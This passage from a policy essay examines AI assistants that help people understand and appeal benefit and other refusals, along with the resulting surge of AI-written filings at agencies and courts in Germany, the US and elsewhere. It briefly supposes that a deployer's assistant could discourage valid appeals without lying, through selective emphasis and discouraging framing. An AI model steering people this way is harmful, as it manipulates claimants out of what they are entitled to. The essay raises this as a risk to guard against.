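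She may reasonably decide not to check. Suppose again that half the people in her position have a 90% chance of winning and half have 10%, and she relies on the assistant to tell her which group she is in. An appeal now costs her €170 in paperwork and strain, which leaves an average gain of €370 for someone with a strong case and an average loss of €110 for someone with a weak one. If the assistant is wrong one time in five, trusting it without checking costs people €48 on average, so two hours of checking for €40 is worthwhile if it catches every error. If the assistant is wrong one time in ten, the average loss is only €24, which is less than the cost of checking.

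People will therefore check less as assistants improve, and they will miss the errors that remain. About three quarters of the loss in this example falls on people with strong cases who give up because the assistant advised them to. These errors are also the least likely to be noticed, because a reviewer will reject a hopeless appeal but will never see one that wasn't sent.

Checking is hardest for those who need the most help. Someone who could not understand the notice may be unable to tell a right explanation of it from a wrong one. Even the educated young readers in the JudgmentLens study rated DeepSeek's answers as harder to verify than the judgment itself. One described the work as "examining whether the AI's answer was true, not actively analyzing the case." But a lay person can do some useful checks:

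- She can compare every fact the assistant attributes to her with her own papers.
- She can ask for the exact sentence in the letter or the law behind each claim, and then find that sentence in the original.
- She should state her country and the date of the decision. Which? found that chatbots tended to give American information unless the question mentioned the UK, and that some quoted tax rates that had changed.
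- She can confirm deadlines and addresses on an official site or by phone. ChatGPT sent Which? to a pensions advice service that no longer exists.
- She can leave out an important fact on purpose and see whether the assistant asks for it. One participant in the medical trial seems to have tested the model in a similar way.
- She can put the question to a second assistant. If the two disagree, she has a reason to get advice. If they agree, they may still both be wrong, as ChatGPT and Copilot were about the savings limit.

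None of this will reliably reveal an exception that the assistant left out, or how a tribunal would interpret a word like "reasonable". She needs a lawyer or adviser for that, but they can correct a one-page list of claims much faster than they can start from nothing. If she can't read the language of the notice, she can still check the names, dates and amounts, and ask an interpreter to read out the sentence that the assistant relied on. She should also cover her file number and other private details before uploading anything. People interviewed for JudgmentLens worried about exposing such details, and the tool can hide them.

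### Who supplies the assistant

An assistant that the affected person chooses for herself has no stake in the refusal, but it doesn't have the file and may not be neutral. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) compared how chatbots and people judged whether conduct was reasonable in the legal sense. The chatbots mostly agreed with the people, but leaned more towards the government and corporations. The consumer group Which? similarly thought some AI answers on flight compensation were too favourable to airlines. A claimant who asks whether it was reasonable to refuse her may therefore get a slightly discouraging answer.

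Caputo argues that government agencies, which hold the case files, should use AI to explain their decisions and help people appeal. He wants a "scrutable" state, one whose actions outsiders can understand well enough to question. Agencies send form letters because writing individual explanations by hand costs too much, and AI removes most of that cost. A claimant refused disability benefits could learn that her medical evidence did not rule out desk work, which jobs the agency thought she could do, and what evidence an appeal would need. The system could also tell her the deadline and the steps. Caputo would not let it recommend whether to appeal, since that could count as practising law without a licence.

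An agency or company saves money when people accept a wrong refusal. Its assistant could discourage someone from appealing without lying, by dwelling on the weak points of her case, mentioning the appeal last, or describing the process as long and uncertain. She might also trust the assistant more than she should because it has her file and answers politely.

Caputo recognises this danger and wants safeguards so that explanations give the actual reasons, not ones composed afterwards to discourage appeals. For the assistants that would explain proposed rules, he suggests that an independent body review samples of their output and that people be able to sue over bias. Both ideas would also work for explanations of refusals. Officials can write misleading letters by hand, as he points out, but a letter is a fixed document that a lawyer can read later. A chatbot may tell each claimant something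 different, so a claimant would need a copy of her conversation and the right to use it in her appeal.

A public body or charity with no part in the decision could supply the assistant instead. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025) describes an early version, a chatbot for SNAP, the American food benefit. Its designers gave it the official policy manual and told it to admit uncertainty. A policy manager from the benefits agency and the head of a non-profit tried it and recommended answers that a ten- or eleven-year-old could read. Two experts' opinions don't show that it helps claimants, and the manager's agency has its own interest in the answers.

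It would probably make sense for the deployer to provide the file in a form that software can read, and for an ombudsman or legal aid office to run the assistant that explains it and answer for the assistant's mistakes. The deployer would then pay for the part that only it can do, and public money or a levy would fund the rest. The office would also need staff who can test the assistant. Otherwise it would depend on the company that sold the assistant, a risk Caputo raises about agencies.

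### Free and paid tools

People who pay for AI can usually get better models and use them for longer, and the difference in accuracy can be large. In *Confidently Wrong*, the small, cheap model GPT-5-nano got 48.8% of the cases on the English-language requirement right, no better than a coin toss, while the frontier models got them all right. Someone using a free tool may not know which model answered, and a wrong answer will look as tidy as a right one.

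Lack of internet access is a barrier as well as price. Shin and colleagues found that people were more likely to use AI for complaints where more households had internet access, so those without it fall further behind. But early use was also highest where more people speak a language other than English at home, and those who adopted AI had been less likely to get relief without it. Shin and colleagues therefore call AI an equaliser. Caputo similarly argues that ordinary people may gain more from AI than wealthy parties, who will buy better systems but already had lawyers.

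AI assistants can plausibly take over drafting, since almost any current chatbot writes a better letter than most people can. It is less certain that they can take over the work of understanding the decision. The law students in the LexPilot study would have got more out of the same assistant because they told it more of what mattered. Free subscriptions to a better model would not close that gap, and public money would probably do more good if spent on a tool that asks users the right questions.

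## What AI assistants add for courts, agencies and other users

With an AI assistant, drafting takes almost no effort, but someone at the court or agency still has to read the document, check it against the file and answer it. For example, a hypothetical agency gets 1,000 challenges a year. After claimants start using assistants, more of them write in and their letters get longer.

| | Before | After |
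|---|---|---|
| Challenges a year | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Time to write each one | 4 hours | 10 minutes |
| Time to read each one | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| Hours spent by citizens | 4,000 | about 400 |
| Hours spent by the agency | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Total hours | 5,000 | about 5,400 |

The total work has hardly changed, but the agency now does 92% of it instead of 20%. If it still has only 1,000 staff hours, it can read 500 of the 2,500 letters, and the queue grows by 2,000 a year. Everyone in the queue then waits longer, including people who wrote two careful pages by hand.

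Ten minutes leaves a claimant no time to check what the assistant wrote. If each claimant spent another hour cutting irrelevant passages and invented rulings, and this brought the agency's reading time back to one hour per claim, the total would still be about 5,400 hours, but the agency's share would fall to 2,500. Few claimants have much reason to do this, because an official will check the text if they don't.

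### How common the surges are

Schmitz and colleagues use the term *agentic flooding* for a surge in the number or complexity of requests that strains a public service and is caused by people's use of AI. To look for cases, they had a language model with web search list services in 12 countries that might be affected, which produced 2,288 candidates. They kept a candidate only if AI could plausibly make submitting requests easier, there was evidence that demand had changed, and an official or another reputable source attributed the change to AI.

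That left 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions. Officials blamed AI in 58 of them. Submissions had become longer or more complex in 76 cases and more numerous in 50. Most of the people involved acted in good faith, though a few cases were organised campaigns, such as mass challenges to American voters' registrations.

The researchers make no causal claim. They have yearly figures for only 25 cases, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT existed. Every case was included because somebody blamed AI, so the collection can't show how often the blame is deserved. It probably also misses some surges, because officials can recognise AI much more easily in a rambling letter than in a form with short boxes. The effects so far have been moderate.

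Australia's federal government considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests, citing a wave of AI-generated requests, and opposition politicians called its plans undemocratic. The country's Fair Work Commission, which hears disputes over dismissal and pay, estimates that its workload has grown by 70% in three years, according to The Next Web's *Australia’s workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload* (2026). In the ten months to April 2026 it received 44,039 cases, about 20% more per month than in the previous year, which was itself a record. The commission blames AI only in part, along with tight budgets and a rise in people representing themselves.

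TechRadar's *Everyone's got a free lawyer* reports that UK councils and other public bodies face more and longer complaints with no extra money to handle them. Ireland's data protection regulator has also had a surge in complaints and advises people to send "something short and to the point" (Brennan, 2026, *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI*). AI tools have also sent people to the European Ombudsman, which is less clearly a problem, at least when it was the right office for them.

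### German social courts

Germany's social courts decide disputes over benefits, pensions and public health insurance. The court in Duisburg serves about 2.3 million people. People who cannot wait for a full case can file an urgent application for a provisional ruling. According to Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026), these applications rose by 53% in 2025, from 705 to 1,080, while all new cases rose by 13%.

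The court thinks AI is largely responsible for the jump, which began in the second half of the year. Many of the applicants had no lawyer, and their texts were often extremely long and cited rulings that did not exist. The court says people turn to AI to get past a language barrier or because they cannot find a specialist lawyer. Germany has about 1,600 specialists in social law, compared with more than 11,000 in employment law.

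Urgent applications over basic income support surged from 503 to 728 in 2025, but this was still well below the 1,273 the court received in 2016, long before ChatGPT. Ordinary lawsuits over the same benefit rose by only 1%. Other users were not yet waiting much longer, since urgent cases took 1.65 months on average, compared with 1.6 the year before. The court closed 8% fewer cases, but it also had 6% less judges' working time.

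The national increases in 2026 are steeper. From January to July, urgent court cases against jobcentres, the offices that pay basic income support, rose by 125% compared with the same months of 2025. Lawsuits rose by 19%, and objections sent to the jobcentres rose by 31%. Sell (2026), in *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut*, takes these figures from welfare campaigners and from a report that gives growing hardship among people on low incomes as one possible explanation. taz reports that Germany had also replaced the benefit with a harsher one by November.

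Officials disagree about how much of this is due to AI. In an interview with Rath (2026) in *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht*, the president of the Federal Social Court warned that AI-driven urgent cases could block the courts. The federal government, however, told the Bundestag that it had no concrete findings of a current rise in AI-written submissions.

### American federal courts

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million civil cases in the US federal courts, excluding prisoners' cases and organised mass litigation. Self-represented litigants, people who go to court without a lawyer, appeared in about 11% of new cases every year from 2005 to 2022, and in 16.8% in 2025. The annual number of these cases rose from an average of 23,210 to 41,490, while the number of cases brought by lawyers did not fall.

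Several details of the growth in self-represented cases are consistent with AI being a cause. Nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs rather than defendants. It was concentrated in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where writing up the facts is much of the work, and was almost absent from patent cases. All but six states had more self-represented cases in 2025 than in any year before 2023.

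Shah and Levy also ran 1,600 complaints, 200 from each year from 2019 to 2026, through a commercial program that detects AI-written text. The program flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. The sample included complaints written by lawyers, and self-represented people were underrepresented in it, so the share among self-represented people could well be higher.

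Courts are not taking longer over self-represented cases, but these cases now generate more filings, orders and hearings on average. In mid-2025, the self-represented cases in each court produced 158% more of these entries in their first 180 days than such cases did before AI. Much of the increase came from a larger number of cases, but entries per case also rose by 38%. Entries per case rose by 23% in cases with lawyers, so lawyers are also adding to the courts' reading.

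Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *Artificial Access to Justice*, found almost the same rise in 2.8 million federal filings, from 11.3% to 16.9%. He then checked self-represented complaints about civil rights and certain other federal laws for signs of AI, excluding those written on standard forms, and flagged 13.9% after allowing for false alarms. The flagged complaints cited more law, and a disproportionate number came from first-time plaintiffs.

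The flagged complaints also did worse. Judges dismissed 61.1% of them and 53.6% of the others, and plaintiffs won 6.4% of the flagged cases and 8.4% of the rest, according to Cohen-Sasson's figures in Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*. AI may not have caused the difference, because people whose cases were too weak to attract a lawyer may be the most likely to use a chatbot. Cohen-Sasson suggests that the effort of drafting used to filter such cases out. Among American consumer complaints, by contrast, those that AI had probably written did better.

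### Other explanations, and the word "burden"

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects to Shah and Levy's methods and tone. It points out that self-represented filings began rising in 2021, before ChatGPT, as household debt was growing. People who fall behind on debts end up in court and cannot pay lawyers. The growth is concentrated in "simple" cases, which are largely the ones that poorer people have. The biggest jump came in 2025, when the federal government was also dropping enforcement work that had protected consumers and civil rights.

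These are good reasons not to credit AI with the whole rise, but hardship alone doesn't easily explain its size. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts told Law360 Pulse that self-represented filings grew by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013. Georgetown Law counts a 42% rise from 2008 to 2012, which is still well short of the near-doubling since 2022. Shah and Levy don't claim to have identified a causal effect, but they call the increase "technology-driven" in their conclusion, which invites the criticism.

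The response is less persuasive on the detection software. It cites research showing that such tools wrongly flag people writing in a second language and miss text that someone has paraphrased. It also says nobody had tested this software on legal writing, but the 800 older complaints were such a test, and the software raised one false alarm. If the software missed cases, the real share would be above 18%. The response also wrongly treats all 1,600 complaints as coming from self-represented people.

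The strongest objection is to describing poor litigants as a burden, because they are using the only help they can afford, and companies that file debt collection suits in bulk also use AI. German justice ministers make a related complaint about lawyers in the Justizministerkonferenz's *Sachgerechte Rechtsanwaltsvergütung in zivilgerichtlichen Massenverfahren* (2026), saying that specialist firms are straining the civil courts with standardised mass claims, some of them already written with AI. A judge's hour costs the same whoever uses it, so it makes little sense to worry only about filings from people without lawyers.

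### Waste, or claims that confusion used to suppress

The surge can be seen as a burden on officials, who have to read hundreds of pages that lead nowhere, or as a benefit to people who were always entitled to something but had given up because they could not understand the letter, like the claimant with the €600 refusal. A few cases fit both descriptions. For example, a tenant in New Zealand used AI to claim $40,000 over problems that included unsafe drinking water and a broken dryer, and the tribunal awarded $80.

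The overall success rate is a poor guide. Suppose that 333 of the agency's original 1,000 challenges succeeded:

| Successes among the 2,500 | Success rate | What the extra 1,500 challenges achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 333 | 13% | Nothing |
| 500 | 20% | 167 more corrected decisions |
| 833 | 33% | 500 more, the same rate as before |

In the middle row, AI would have brought in 167 people with good claims, but an official who saw the rate drop from 33% to 20% might conclude that the added claims were worthless. The extra work came to 4,000 staff hours, or 24 hours for each additional correction. In the bottom row it would be eight hours per correction, or three if the letters had stayed short.

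Among self-represented American cases that ended within 180 days, settlements rose from roughly 390 a quarter before AI to over 900, and dismissals rose from roughly 1,200 to over 2,500. By a rough calculation, about 28% of these additional cases were settlements, compared with 25% before. The new cases were apparently no worse than the old ones, but self-represented litigants won outright in under 1% of cases both before and after. Some defendants will also have settled just to be rid of the case.

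The German evidence is harder to interpret. Sell reports that about a third of the lawsuits against jobcentres that ended in 2025 brought at least a partial correction, as did between a quarter and a third of the objections. Errors or omissions by the jobcentre accounted for 51% of the successful objections. These rates are substantial, but they mostly describe people who complained before the 2026 surge, and the steepest rise is in urgent applications, not objections or lawsuits. In Duisburg, 33% of all lawsuits succeeded at least in part, but only 17% of those over basic income support did.

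Losing doesn't always mean a claim was bad. A lawyer who defends companies in Ohio told Law360 Pulse about a woman who filed five or six very long amended complaints, probably written with AI. The court struck most of them and then dismissed her case. He thought a lawyer could have recovered something for her.

A court could settle much of this by drawing a random sample of new cases each year and having someone assess their merits, ignoring the quality of the writing. It could then compare first-time filers without lawyers in 2022 with first-time filers without lawyers now. If the number of sound claims has risen along with the number of filings, the surge consists largely of claims that confusion had kept people from filing, but if it has stayed flat, the surge is waste. I guess from the American settlements that the surge is a mixture, with more sound claims than the officials' complaints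 suggest.

### Where each response puts the cost

Governments had responded in 56% of the cases Schmitz and colleagues collected, mostly with small steps such as guidance on using AI. The researchers expect fees and similar obstacles to become the usual response, because these are the only measures an agency can introduce quickly once a surge has started.

| Response | Who bears most of the cost | What it changes |
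|---|---|---|
| Fee | Everyone who files, especially people short of cash | Fewer letters, but not shorter ones |
| Length limit | The person filing, who must decide what to leave out | Shorter letters, but not fewer |
| Identity check | People without digital identification | Fewer repeat or organised submissions |
| Structured form | The agency, which has to design it | Shorter and more complete submissions |
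| AI triage | The agency, and anyone whose point the software misses | Faster reading |
| Automatic entitlement | The agency and the public budget | No application to read |

Germany's social courts charge benefit claimants nothing, but that may change. According to taz, the state justice ministers called in November 2026 for measures against AI-written urgent applications, possibly including a "protective fee". Saxony's minister is considering a fee after complaints of up to 300 pages, according to Die Sachsen News' *Bericht* (2026).

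A fee can easily deter stronger cases and let weaker ones through. Without AI, the €600 claimant needed a 58% chance of winning to make an appeal worthwhile, and with an assistant whose work she didn't check, she needed 32%. A €50 fee raises these thresholds to 67% and 40%. A claimant with a 60% chance who wrote her own letter would then not appeal, while one with a 45% chance who used a chatbot still would. Restoring the 58% threshold for AI users would take a €160 fee, which would raise the threshold for people working without AI to 85%. Refunding winners would soften this effect, but someone whose benefit has just stopped may not have €50 to pay up front.

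*Justizministerkonferenz 2026* (Schebitz, 2026) reports that the justice ministers are examining a fee for AI-written applications only. This would spare people who write without AI, but courts would have to prove who had used it, and people who used it because their German was poor would have to pay. Fees also do not always keep filings down. Filing a civil case in an American federal court costs $405, which judges can waive for people who cannot afford it, yet self-represented filings nearly doubled.

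Length limits address the problem more directly, since long texts were more common than higher numbers of submissions in Schmitz and colleagues' cases. In the invented example, a limit that brought reading time back to one hour per submission would halve the agency's work, from 5,000 hours to 2,500. An assistant can shorten a text in seconds, and most people who write without one would never reach the limit. But a lay person might cut the one fact that matters because she doesn't recognize its importance.

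Identity checks let an agency cap the number of submissions per person, which would help against an organised campaign of information requests. They would help courts much less. Shah and Levy's early analysis suggests that repeat filers account for only a small part of the growth, and Cohen-Sasson's flagged complaints came disproportionately from newcomers.

**Structured forms** collect the facts that the official needs, which also helps with AI assistants' tendency to answer when information is missing. The German judges' association NRV (2026) proposes assisted digital access to the social courts for both urgent and ordinary cases. It points out that judges must check AI-written arguments as carefully as any others. Building a good form takes money and often a change in the law. A cheaper option, which the Fair Work Commission is adding to its forms, is a request that people disclose their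 use of AI. This alerts staff to check citations, but they still have to do all the checking.

AI triage is already fairly common. In 21 of the 84 cases, agencies had introduced AI tools in response to the surge. Germany's justice ministers think AI can help judges organise a file and set the two sides' arguments side by side (Justizministerkonferenz, *KI-Einsatz im Zivilprozess effektiv gestalten*, 2026). In the American federal courts, interim guidance bars judges from using it to draft opinions. If triage software leaves an unusual fact out of its summary, the person who supplied the fact will lose without knowing why. She would also have to understand a second AI system in addition to the one she was challenging.

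**Automatic entitlement** means paying people what the records show they are owed, without an application. Claimants have nothing to write and officials have nothing to read, but it works only where the state already holds the facts, and it can cost much more in benefits. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions bases its budgets on how many people have claimed in the past, so it saves money when some never do. Better first decisions would also reduce writing and reading, because fewer people would need to object. If jobcentres receive about half a million objections a year, a quarter to a third succeed, and half of those succeed because of the jobcentre's own mistakes, careful work would prevent about 64,000 to 85,000 objections a year.

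### Private, collective and zero-sum requests

The right response also depends on who gains from a request. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* separates requests that help only the person making them, such as benefit claims, from those that also help others, such as pothole reports. In a third group, one side can succeed only if the other fails, as when neighbours object to a building plan.

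For private requests, mySociety, a British civic technology charity, wants agencies to decide openly how to ration their time, because obstacles favour people with more resources. The British Academy, for example, chooses partly at random among grant applications that meet a minimum score.

Collective requests can reduce the total number of requests, because once one person has an answer, others need not ask. The charity mySociety has an interest in this argument because it runs WhatDoTheyKnow, a website that publishes freedom of information requests with the replies, but the logic is sound. A fee would be a particularly bad choice, since it would discourage someone whose request might have saved the agency from a hundred others.

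In zero-sum disputes, AI lets both sides write more, and neither gains. Planning officers who use the number of objections to gauge local feeling will find it less and less reliable. mySociety would redesign such procedures so that people have less reason to send as many objections as possible.

Challenges to automated decisions can help an agency find errors that affect many people. Suppose software counts the income of 1,000 claimants twice, and AI assistants help 400 of them write in. An agency that treats the letters as 400 private disputes will read the same argument 400 times. If it groups them, it can find the error without a separate audit, fix the software and correct the other 600 files too. To do this, it would need to record what each challenge was about, which is much easier with a structured form.

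### When deployers answer with AI

A deployer can use the same tools as its claimants. Suppose the invented agency answers all 2,500 challenges with fluent five-page refusals, each of which takes an hour longer to work through than the old form letter. Citizens would then have 2,500 extra hours of reading, six times as long as they now spend writing. They may pass the refusals to their assistants, which would draft each reply in another ten minutes. Further rounds would take both sides very little effort until the dispute reached a judge or ombudsman, who would have to read the whole exchange.

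There is little evidence that this is happening yet. In Schmitz and colleagues' cases, most of the tools that agencies had adopted handle a single step, such as detecting forged medical certificates. Some governments already use AI to draft standard letters. In the American federal courts, both sides are adding more documents to each case. Shah and Levy warn of an arms race, but they cannot tell from their data whether one side is reacting to the other.

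Kémy Adé's refusal is perhaps the closest documented example. But nobody outside the department knows whether the software produced the false job duties, and the refusal letter was not a reply to an AI-written challenge.

AI-written notices could also reduce the work on both sides. A short letter listing the income on file and the rule applied to it would let many people see that a refusal was right, so they would not write in. But a deployer that benefits when people give up has less reason to send that letter than a long one. A company that received five times as many requests could also use the increase as an excuse to stop human review, which Colorado's new act requires only "to the extent commercially reasonable".
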